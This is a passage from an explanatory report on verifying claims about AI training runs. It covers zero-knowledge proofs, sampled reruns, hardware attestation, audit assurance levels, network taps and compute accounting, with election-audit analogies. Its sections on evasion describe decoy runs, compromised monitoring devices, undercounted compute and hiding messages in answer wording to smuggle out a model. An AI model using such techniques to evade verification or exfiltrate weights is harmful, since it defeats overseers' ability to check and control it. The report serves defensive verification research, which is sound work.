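The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (16, 22), and multiplying A by that result gives (60, 136). Multiplying C by r also gives (60, 136), so the statement passes. If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the last result would have been (60, 137). This method, Freivalds' algorithm, saves little work on matrices this small, but for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the width of Llama 3.1, it takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion.

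Proof systems use similar shortcuts on numbers that stay hidden behind commitments. They first turn the calculation into equations between whole numbers, and the developer must account for every intermediate value, so producing a proof takes a lot of computing resources. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights took about 2.9 terabytes of chip memory in total, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small add-on to the model.

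### Half a million times the work?

Baker and colleagues estimated that cryptographic proofs multiply the computing required by about 500,000. They called the figure back-of-the-envelope and based it on running a model, not training one. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, on a chip that can normally process 668 tokens a second with that model. Baker and colleagues assumed that each proof covered one token, so the chip could normally process about 536,000 tokens (803 × 668) in the time taken to prove one.

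But Xia and colleagues' survey notes that the 803 seconds covered a passage of 2,048 tokens. That is 0.39 seconds per token, which would make the multiple about 260. The true figure is probably higher, because a chip can process a ready-made passage faster than it writes new text. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 1,000 or more as typical, and Xia and colleagues report about 1,000 for the fine-tuning step. Baker and colleagues' number was much too high, but their conclusion was reasonable, because a multiple of 1,000 would turn a $100 million training run into a $100 billion one.

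### The June 2026 design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs are impractical only if developers make them in the usual way. Earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work on the chips' own arithmetic, because A × (B × r) and C × r round differently even when C is right. The new design gives up the shortcut and proves the chips' exact results, rounding included, but only for randomly chosen numbers in randomly chosen steps. It has six parts:

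1. *Commitments before training.* The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification covers the layers, the settings, the seed for shuffling the data and the order in which the chips add numbers. It stays secret, whereas earlier proofs revealed the model's design.
2. *Hashes during training.* At every step, the developer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, which makes 756 roots per step, covering about 35 gigabytes of numbers.
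3. *Network observations.* A device on the cables between servers hashes the messages that the chips send each other.
4. *A first-step proof.* The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one complete training step on them from the committed starting weights, and proves that it followed the specification.
5. *Sampled step proofs.* Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random seed. After training, the verifier signs the finished chain of hashes and reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and numbers to check. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen numbers match the published hashes and follow from their inputs.
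6. *Running limits.* Each step proof adds that step's operations to a running total, and the developer can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds a limit it committed to in advance.

In symbols, with F for the total after t steps, the last part requires

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step(t) and F(t) ≤ F_max

If each step takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations and the limit is 4 × 10²⁵, the developer can prove step 105,263 but not the one after it.

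The developer makes the proofs with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a public program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The public program only checks calculations from the training run. To check one number in a matrix product, it confirms that the number, and the row and column used to calculate it, match the published hashes, then recalculates the number. Checking a whole step of Llama 3.1 this way takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ equations, compared with about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ to check every number.

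The verifier has to trust this program, the definitions of eight built-in operations such as multiplication and square roots, and the mathematics of the proof system. This list is short, but everyone who checks a proof relies on it. If one definition left out a rule, a developer could prove a false claim, and ten laptops from ten makers would all accept the proof. The definitions must also match how each type of chip rounds numbers, and engineers currently have to write them by hand for each type.

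### What 4,605 random numbers can miss

The formula for ballot challenges also works for the numbers in a matrix. The design uses 4,605 random picks for most matrices, so if 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

| Share of numbers that are wrong | Chance that 4,605 picks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 10⁻²¹¹ |
| 1% | About 10⁻²⁰ |
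| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 63% |

If only 0.1 percent of the numbers are wrong, the verifier needs 46,052 picks to bring the chance of missing them all back down to 10⁻²⁰. A single wrong number in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384 has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of being among 4,605 picks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the 1 percent as an adjustable setting, but nobody has yet worked out how few numbers a clever developer would need to change.

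The 10⁻²⁰ figure also applies only to steps the verifier checks. If the developer tampered with 1 percent of the steps and the verifier checks 1,000 at random, the verifier will miss every bad step with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the developer tampered with only one step in 100,000, the same number of checks has a 1 percent chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore call their method "detection-grade".

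Proving one full step of Llama 3.1 would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Proving 1,000 steps would cost $14 million, or 14 percent of a $100 million training budget. But the design's headline overhead of 2 to 10 percent includes only about $326,000 for proofs, enough for ten full steps and 10,600 smaller checks. If 1 percent of steps are bad, ten random steps have only about a 10 percent chance of including a bad one. The smaller checks improve the odds of detection, but only if the tampering affects the part they test. The 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ chance of missing every bad step therefore applies to the $14 million plan, not to the one with the headline overhead.

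A verifier who only wants to confirm the total compute can spend much less. Suppose the developer trained on α times as much data as it committed to. Only one step in α then uses data from the committed set, so Q random checks expose the extra data with probability

1 − α^(−Q)

If the developer used twice the declared data, seven checks give the verifier a 99 percent chance of detecting it. If the developer used only 10 percent more than declared, the same chance requires 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of enforcing a compute limit at $15,000 to $25,000. The checks find extra data only if the extra steps are in the record. If the developer leaves them out, the verifier has to rely on the network device to count them.

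### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system. Most of the estimated 2 to 10 percent overhead comes from making training repeatable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured that part on a much smaller model, while the figures for hashing and proving are estimates. In June 2026, they expected a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, and listed 13 open problems to solve along the way.

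The design covers only pre-training in a single data centre, and only for "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network chooses a few groups of weights for each token, and the proof would have to cover those choices too. Reinforcement learning and runs spread over several sites also need extensions that don't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier. For now, the design fits a run like Llama 3.1's much better than the newest ones.

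They consider one problem the riskiest. Training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards through the model to find the gradient for each weight. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has ever demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million weights or more. Taken literally, this is wrong, and their own paper cites the counterexamples:

- *zkDL* (2023) proved training steps, including backpropagation, for networks with what Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put at tens of millions of weights.
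- VeriLoRA proved fine-tuning steps for language models with up to 13 billion weights, but the training changed only a small add-on.

Both used whole-number arithmetic. The detailed statement of the problem makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in the chips' own arithmetic. It calls for a proof for a model with at least a million weights whose gradients match the chips' results bit for bit. If that is impossible, it says, the whole protocol will need a redesign.

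No later work appears to have solved this. A November 2026 survey by Xia and colleagues lists proofs of fine-tuning steps that take between 17 seconds and about four minutes each, but no proof of a full pre-training step for a large language model. One of the faster systems, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), guarantees correct updates only to within a rounding tolerance. Proofs of *running* a model have improved much more. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, on a newer chip but with a model more than twice the size.

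*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, leaves backpropagation out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves how well the model scores on it. The main operations take 131 seconds to prove for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training lasted. This could help with claims about tests, because the developer can't swap in a tamer model after seeing the questions. The proof provides no evidence about the data or compute that produced the model.

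Accidental hardware errors are another open problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips to make roughly 100 to 1,000 silent errors during a run the size of Llama 3.1's. If 120 of 100,000 steps contain one, a sample of 1,000 steps will include about one faulty step on average. The developer can't prove that step correct, even though it did nothing wrong, and a dishonest developer could pass off tampering as silent errors.

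One of the design's co-authors has since sought funding to develop the theory. According to the application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), if the project fails, the most likely reason is that every protocol turned out to be either too expensive or open to attack.

### A valid proof of a fictitious run

Even if researchers solve all 13 problems, a proof will cover only what the developer committed to. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include the network device to make it harder for a developer to invent a consistent record.

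In the one-weight model, the developer could falsely claim that it used the example x = 2, y = 3. A proof wouldn't expose the lie, because that example does take the weight from 2 to 1.6.

With a large model, running a decoy is easier than finding such a substitute. The developer carries out a modest run that obeys every rule, records it honestly and proves each step, while training the model it really wants on another cluster. Here the recorded arithmetic did take place, but it did not produce that model. No proof system can detect this from the record alone, because the equations contain no information about where the chips were or what else they were doing.

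A dishonest voting device exploits the same gap when it encrypts a vote for Brown after Alice presses "Adams". Some voting systems require a proof that each encrypted ballot contains a permitted choice. The device can produce a valid proof because Brown is a permitted choice. The proof doesn't expose the fraud because its equations don't include which button Alice pressed.

For a training run, the division looks like this:

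| What a proof can establish | What somebody has to observe |
|---|---|
| The checked steps follow the committed specification | The developer's chips carried out those steps to train the model in question |
| The recorded batches come from the committed dataset | The model learned from nothing else |
| The recorded steps stay within the compute limit | The record is complete, and no other cluster did further training |
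| The committed model gets a certain test score | The developer uses that model and not another |
| The choice of steps to check follows from the seed | The developer published its record before it could learn the seed |

Further proofs could move part of the fourth row to the left. If the developer attached a proof to every answer from its public service, users could tell that the answers came from the committed model. They still wouldn't know which model the developer uses internally.

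For the first row, the design relies on the network device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny neural network split between two computers. The first computer calculates one layer and sends the result to the second, and the device hashes the message on the way. When the verifier picks a number from that layer, the developer must prove that the same number appears in its record and at the right place in the message. An invented record would therefore have to match the traffic that crossed the cable.

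But the device can't see messages that chips exchange inside a single server, or anything in a data centre where no such device is installed. The security analysis also doesn't cover a developer who tampers with the device or colludes with whoever controls it. Such a developer could produce valid proofs that its record matches the device's false observations.

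## Which of the verifier's tools depend on the developer?

A check's result is only meaningful if certain hardware and software work correctly. Security engineers call these the check's trusted computing base. For a proof of training, it includes the network device and the program that checks the proof, and for a rerun it includes a whole cluster of computers. Baker and colleagues write that a verifier needs uncompromised software and hardware to run its checks securely. But the verifier may have to use equipment that the developer owns, or buy from the developer's suppliers.

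### Who has been compromised?

A dishonest developer can change its logs and usage counters, so they prove very little. Proofs still work, and so do reruns on computers the verifier controls, but both cover only the steps in the developer's record. Employees may know about steps the record leaves out, and Baker and colleagues suggest letting them report violations anonymously and offering them rewards. Whether that works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are to the company.

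An honest developer can also make a false claim if someone has broken into its systems. Suppose an intruder alters the training software so that it uses extra data. The developer's staff will sincerely give wrong answers in interviews. If the intruder made the change after the developer committed to its code and data, a rerun or proof of an affected step can expose it. If the change came earlier, the developer committed to the altered software, so a rerun or proof will match the commitment. An honest developer will still help the verifier, and can provide backups and invoices that the intruder may not have reached. However, a mismatch can look the same whether the developer or an intruder caused it, so a dishonest developer can blame a break-in.

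An attacker who controls the verifier's computers can make every check pass, make an honest developer fail, or steal the developer's secrets. Proofs and published hashes remain reliable because anyone else can check them again. Reruns are more vulnerable because the developer will let very few people handle its weights and data, so outsiders hear only "pass" or "fail" and can't repeat the work. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to vet their staff, guard their hardware and keep their findings on a secure system.

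A verifier may also depend on the developer for equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave workspace and company equipment to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This lets evaluators see a company's systems from the inside, but a dishonest company that supplied their computers could control what those computers displayed.

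Finally, a supplier's fault can affect both the developer and the verifier. If both use the same faulty chips, a rerun may repeat the fault and match the record, which is called a common-mode failure. Attestation by those chips doesn't help either, because it relies on the same manufacturer. Proofs are more reliable here because they are defined by what a chip should calculate. A chip that calculates something else can't produce a passing proof of the affected numbers, and the verifier can check the proof on another manufacturer's computer.

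Reruns on another maker's chips would help too, but making training repeatable across makers slows it down considerably, as with OPEN-1B. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware. The verifier could also imitate the developer's chips in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated that this would take roughly 10,000 times the normal computing, making it impractical for all but tiny samples.

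### What each layer could hide

A check on a training run can depend on all of the following layers. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a piece of hardware, and a driver is the software that lets other programs use it.

| Layer | Who supplies it | Checks that presuppose it | What a false reading would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | Chip designers and manufacturers | Attestation, operation counts, reruns on the same type of chip | Extra operations, or software other than what the developer declared |
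| Drivers and compilers | Chip designers and open-source projects | Reruns, operation counts, inspection of source code | A difference between the code the verifier read and the code that ran |
| Training framework and custom code | Open-source projects and the developer | Reruns, estimates of the compute per step | A training step that does something besides what the developer described |
| Logs and usage counters | The developer, or a cloud company that rents it chips | Compute totals, choice of steps to rerun | A missing stage of training |
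| Facility for reruns | The verifier, the developer or both | Re-execution | A mismatch between the record and the rerun |
| Access to staff and sites | The developer | Interviews, inspections, counts of chips | Undeclared runs or whole clusters |

A verifier that buys its own computers solves only part of its problem. Even if it builds and guards the facility itself, the code, data and checkpoints still come from the developer.

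Access to staff can matter more than access to files. Chiodo, the mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need to talk to people, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also worried that auditors who work alongside employees will befriend them and become reluctant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

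### One claim through every layer

Suppose a developer says that a run used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The verifier can calculate this in two ways. One starts from the model, with 150 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

The other starts from the hardware. The developer used 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they averaged 40 percent of that speed for 26 days, or about 2.25 million seconds:

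10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.25 × 10⁶) = 9 × 10²⁴

The answers agree, but every figure comes from the developer or its suppliers.

*Chips and firmware.* The chip's designer states its top speed. If the chips are 20 percent faster than stated, the run used 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with others whose speed the verifier knows, or scanning their circuits. Nvidia's H100 also has counters that track operations directly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these counters the weakest of three metering designs against someone trying to cheat, because they are meant for debugging and can be accessed through firmware.

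*Drivers and compilers.* The verifier's figure for the chips' average speed, 40 percent of their top speed, comes from software that reads the counters through a driver. If the real figure was 45 percent, the total was 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations. The compiler matters too, because it determines which operations the chips carry out for given source code.

*Training framework and custom code.* The rule of six operations per weight per token is for ordinary training, and unusual code may need more. Inefficient code is also a problem if the verifier wants to know whether the chips did any *other* work. Baker and colleagues warn that code with many unnecessary instructions can undermine this kind of accounting by making a declared job seem responsible for more of the chips' activity than it should be.

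*Logs and usage counters.* According to the logs, the run took 26 days. If they omit a later four-day stage on the same chips, the total was 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. When a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's own billing records include the hours of chip use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates checking these records as ready to use now, but one company's records don't cover chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere.

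Rerunning a sample of training steps at a separate facility can confirm the size of the model and the amount of text in each step, but whoever controls the facility can falsify the result. Even if the facility is run honestly, reruns can't count steps that are missing from the record.

*Staff and sites.* Somebody has to visit the sites to confirm that there were 10,000 chips, because with 11,200 the run would have exceeded the threshold. The developer can influence which buildings the inspectors see and which employees they meet.

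An error of just over 11 percent in any one of the hardware figures would make the claim false. If the developer had claimed 10²⁴ operations, the true figure would have to be ten times as high to reach the threshold, which would be much harder to hide. A verifier with imperfect evidence can therefore be fairly confident about a run far below the threshold, but it needs much better evidence for one just below it.

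### Attestation and the manufacturer's key

Some chips can produce signed evidence of what software they are running. This is attestation, and it is attractive because the evidence does not pass through the developer's logs. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the hardware behind it, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE). In simplified form, it works like this:

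1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate, a statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code inside it hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on.
3. The chip combines these hashes in a special register. If the register contains m, each new piece of software changes it to H(m ∥ H(software)). The final value is called the measurement, and it changes if anyone alters a piece of software or the order in which the pieces load.
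4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reply with an old report.
5. The chip puts the measurement and the random number in a report, and signs it with an attestation key that its built-in key has certified.
6. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the chain of certificates back to the manufacturer's own key. It also compares the measurement with the one that the approved software should produce.

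To know what measurement to expect, the verifier should ideally build the approved software from its source code. This requires reproducible builds.

Confidential computing combines attestation with secrecy. The chip encrypts a program's memory with a key that no software can read, so even the people who run the machine see only scrambled data. Two parties who don't trust each other can then use the same program. For example, the developer sends its encrypted model and the verifier sends its encrypted test questions to a program that both have inspected, which returns only "pass" or "fail". The chip's signature confirms that this program produced the answer. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software.

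Frontier-size models don't fit in one chip, so the protection has to extend to many accelerators. Nvidia's H100 has its own key and attestation, and it can exchange encrypted data with the machine's main processor. Chips used for training could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues report that a limited version of this already exists as open-source software.

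Attestation is well suited to cases where the developer is honest but an intruder has broken in. If the intruder replaces software that the chip measures, the measurement changes. But the intruder may be able to change a setting that the measurement leaves out, or alter a program after it has started. Trail of Bits, a security company that audited WhatsApp's private AI service, heavily emphasized incomplete measurements as a source of weaknesses. Even a correct measurement shows only which program is running, so someone still has to establish that the program does what it should.

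Attestation can also miss other work on the same machine. A data centre can run several virtual machines, which are programs that each behave like a separate computer, on one physical machine, and a report from one contains no information about the others. Gloria Z gives the example of 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the reports miss 1 percent of that capacity, the unreported work could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days.

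Dishonest developers pose a harder problem, because the chips are in their buildings. Designers built trusted hardware mainly to resist software attacks, and someone with physical access may be able to extract a chip's keys. Guards and cameras help against a rogue employee, but they help much less if the company that employs the guards is cheating.

The chain of certificates ends at the manufacturer, so anyone who holds its signing key can produce a valid report for any software, even without a chip. Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in Nvidia, Intel or AMD. For a national regulator, that may be a good trade, since a chip company risks its reputation with every customer if it helps one of them lie. It is much less attractive to a foreign government that suspects the manufacturer of working with its rival. Gloria Z considers this the biggest unsolved question about the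 method, and thinks it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country.

### A computer that the verifier can trust

Baker and colleagues divide the work of getting a verifier uncompromised equipment into four tasks for each layer of a computer. Suppliers have to disclose the design, the verifier has to confirm that the real component matches it, experts have to search it for weaknesses, and somebody has to fix what they find.

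Software is the easiest part. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and researchers found over 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in a few recent years. A verifier could instead use a system that does only what its checks require. It could also rely on a hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart, because some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines that an attacker could exploit. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that, after extensive auditing, such a program would be good enough even for high-stakes uses. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification.

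Firmware is harder to check because it helps produce the measurement meant to show whether it is genuine. Corrupted firmware might hide itself, as Thompson's compiler did. Inspectors may therefore have to examine the physical memory that stores it.

To check the chip itself, a laboratory can strip away its layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the disclosed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The work goes faster if the laboratory uses a different copy of the chip to reach each layer, but this destroys every copy.

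The formula for ballot challenges gives a rough cost for inspecting chips. If somebody has tampered with 1 percent of the chips, the laboratory needs to inspect 299 random ones for a 95 percent chance of including a bad chip. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, those chips would cost about $9 million. If the designer put a backdoor in every chip, the laboratory needs only one chip, but that chip will match the disclosed design, so inspectors also have to recognise the backdoor in the design.

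All this is more realistic for the verifier's own equipment than for the developer's. The verifier needs fewer machines, can choose suppliers it trusts, and can run the same calculation on devices from several makers and compare the results. It can do little about a flaw in the accelerators that developers already own, because hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

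Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. They expect that cheaters will probably be able to bypass security features inside AI chips unless the industry makes a major effort. A verifier would do better to do as much of the checking as possible on simple devices of its own.

### How much do auditors take on trust?

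*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rank audits by how much confidence they justify and to indicate which kinds of compromise they could withstand.

AAL-1 is an audit of one AI system that typically takes a few weeks and costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors test the system from outside, see limited private information, and largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they spend months examining samples of training logs, records of how the company allocated its compute, and internal documents. They base their conclusions mainly on this evidence, but assume the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them. Neither level can detect an undisclosed training run, so neither protects against a dishonest developer.

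AAL-3 is meant to detect most concealment, including undisclosed major runs. Auditors may examine any part of the company and monitor it continuously for years. They still assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An honest auditor is little help if every auditor relies on the same falsified monitoring data. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit at this level could miss deception that involves compromised monitoring equipment or a compromised hardware supplier.

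AAL-4 is meant to remove those assumptions as well. It requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and specialists who attack the verification system to find its weaknesses. It also uses attestation, and laboratories destroy sample chips to look for tampering. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, AAL-3 as very difficult at best, and AAL-4 as infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

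Nobody appears to have assigned a level to any audit since then, though access has improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluators received. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access".

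The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had the right to reveal that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

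This assessment seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The access goes well beyond what AAL-1 requires, but AAL-2 takes months at a minimum. AAL-3 would require years of continuous monitoring, and companies could not pay for their own audits. METR largely meets the payment condition because it is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens for running them.

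The assessment also didn't check the size or contents of a training run. Anthropic lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive material that it can't share publicly. So if METR did confirm a figure for training compute, outsiders might see only its conclusion, and would have to trust METR's equipment and judgement as well as its honesty.

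## What could play the part of the paper ballot?

A verifier who can't trust any of the computers involved needs a record that those computers can't alter. Elections have one when voters mark their ballots by hand. If Alice fills in the oval beside "Adams" and feeds the paper into a hacked scanner, the software can miscount her vote, but it can't change her mark on the paper.

### How paper exposes a hacked scanner

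Paper ballots only help if people look at them. In a risk-limiting audit, auditors first set the risk limit, which is the largest chance of missing a wrong result that they will accept. They then read a random sample of ballots by eye. According to *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), they stop early if they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner won, and otherwise carry on until they have counted every ballot by hand.

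Suppose the scanners report that Adams beat Brown by 60 percent to 40, and the risk limit is 5 percent. The auditors keep a score that starts at 1. Each ballot for Adams multiplies it by 1.2 (60 divided by 50), and each ballot for Brown multiplies it by 0.8 (40 divided by 50). They can stop when the score reaches 20, because if Adams didn't really win, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting that high. If 90 of the first 150 ballots are for Adams, the score is

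1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

and the audit is over, whether ten thousand people voted or ten million.

Close races require larger samples, and with a margin of 1 percentage point this method needs about 60,000 ballots on average. Auditors need far fewer if the scanner first commits to its reading of each ballot and they compare randomly chosen ballots with those readings. This is because a misread ballot is direct evidence of a fault, while a ballot for Brown is weak evidence when nearly half the voters chose Brown. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites an estimate of around 1,200 ballots for a 1-point margin and a 5 percent risk limit.

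These calculations assume that the boxes contain every ballot and nothing else. Auditors therefore need a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains, which must not depend on the scanners. Fuller and colleagues point out that errors in the manifest about as large as the winning margin can void the guarantee. Counting every batch by hand is slow, so they propose weighing or measuring the stacks for a rough count, then hand-counting a random selection of batches to test the scanners' more precise counts.

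Somebody also has to guard the ballot boxes. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) calls for a separate check of the physical security, the custody logs and the lists of people who voted. It argues that evidence for the outcome can't be convincing unless there is also convincing evidence that the paper ballots are accurate and complete.

### What a training run leaves behind

For a training run, the equivalent of the paper ballot would be a record made outside the developer's software during the run. Somebody would have to keep that record complete and safe, and the verifier would have to be able to check random parts of it without relying on the developer's computers.

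Nothing in a data centre records training as directly as ink records a vote, because the training happens inside the chips. A verifier can only collect traces of the training, such as the messages that chips exchange or the electricity they use. If these traces come from a device that the developer doesn't control, they give the verifier physical evidence to check the developer's claims against. People can provide evidence too, by counting chips or reporting what they saw.

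| Evidence | What it records | What the verifier must trust | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps at the edge of the data centre | Hashes of the data going in and out | The taps, and that no other route exists | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost | Work whose results stay inside |
| Network taps between groups of chips | Samples of the messages | The taps, and the software that interprets the samples | About 0.2 to 1.5% | Messages inside a server or rack |
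| Power meters | Electricity use over time | The meters, and estimates of the chips' efficiency | Up to one sensor per chip | Which data the chips used |
| Memory challenges | What a machine's memory holds at one moment | A timing device near the machine | Minutes to hours of lost computing | Everything before and after the test |
| Chip counts and inspections | How many chips are where | Inspectors, cameras and sales records | Staff time and access to sites | What the chips are doing |
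| Staff reports and interviews | What employees know | That someone will talk | Low | Secrets that a few loyal people keep |

### Copying the traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. On an optical fibre, a passive splitter can make the copy. This is a piece of glass that sends some of the light down a second fibre, and it contains no software to hack. The tap then hashes the copy and sends only the timestamped hash to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the data that matches them.

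Taps are cheapest on the cables that leave the building. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that a data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 75 gigabytes a second while answering users' questions. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, compared with $9.3 billion for one large data centre. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading.

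However, taps at the edge show only what came in and went out, not what the chips did. They are most useful for stopping a developer from secretly training a model and then taking it elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed for this purpose. A developer could hide information in the spare fields of ordinary messages or in their timing, so the gateway overwrites those fields and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. The replacement values have to be random, and neither side may choose them, so each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two.

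The biggest remaining leak is through the answers the data centre sends to users, because a developer could vary the wording slightly to carry a hidden message. Even if the verifier reran the answers, small rounding differences between computers would leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable calculations would remove most of this capacity. Nobody had built the gateway when Cankaya and colleagues described it, though they expected a demonstration to need only a small team for a few months.

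Taps inside the data centre could record the training itself, since chips that train a model together constantly exchange gradients and other results. But Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap between servers would receive around 100 gigabytes a second. That is more than Cankaya's estimate for all the traffic leaving the building, and it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples.

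The verifier would rerun some of the sampled instructions on secure chips to check that the instructions do what the developer says. It would then have to infer from the samples whether the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Encryption between the chips would make the inference harder, unless the developer shared the keys with a secure facility.

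Messages between chips in the same server or rack usually travel over copper, and an electrical signal is harder to split than light. A tap there would have to read the signal and send it on, or the manufacturer would have to modify its switches. Cankaya warns that these copper-connected groups are growing. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its chips in one group, so if the taps are only between groups, an entire frontier run could finish without sending any messages through a tap.

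A verifier who only wants to rule out large training runs may not need to read the traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between them. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't exchange gradients fast enough to train a large model efficiently. This would suit a data centre that the developer says it uses only for running models.

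### Accounting for the electricity

Compute accounting means measuring how much computing the chips did and checking whether the declared work explains all of it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this with sensors outside the chips.

The simplest is to count the hours for which the chips were active, using electricity meters on each server, and to assume that the developer worked efficiently. Take the earlier claim of 9 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At 40 percent of top speed, the run accounts for

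(9 × 10²⁴) / (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 6.25 million chip-hours

If the meters show 7.2 million, the developer has nearly a million chip-hours to explain.

The weak point is the assumption of 40 percent. A developer that secretly reached 50 percent would have finished the declared run in 5 million chip-hours. It could use the other 1.25 million for 2.25 × 10²⁴ undeclared operations, and the accounts would still balance. The verifier could assume 50 percent for everyone, but then an honest developer that managed only 40 percent would have 1.25 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Better estimates of the achievable percentage would narrow this gap, and the verifier could even help the developer reach the assumed speed.

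The second way is to calculate the number of operations directly from the electricity used. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature, the memory traffic and the wear on the chip. Chips also often repeat some calculations during training because that is quicker than storing the results. These repeats use power but aren't included in the declared total.

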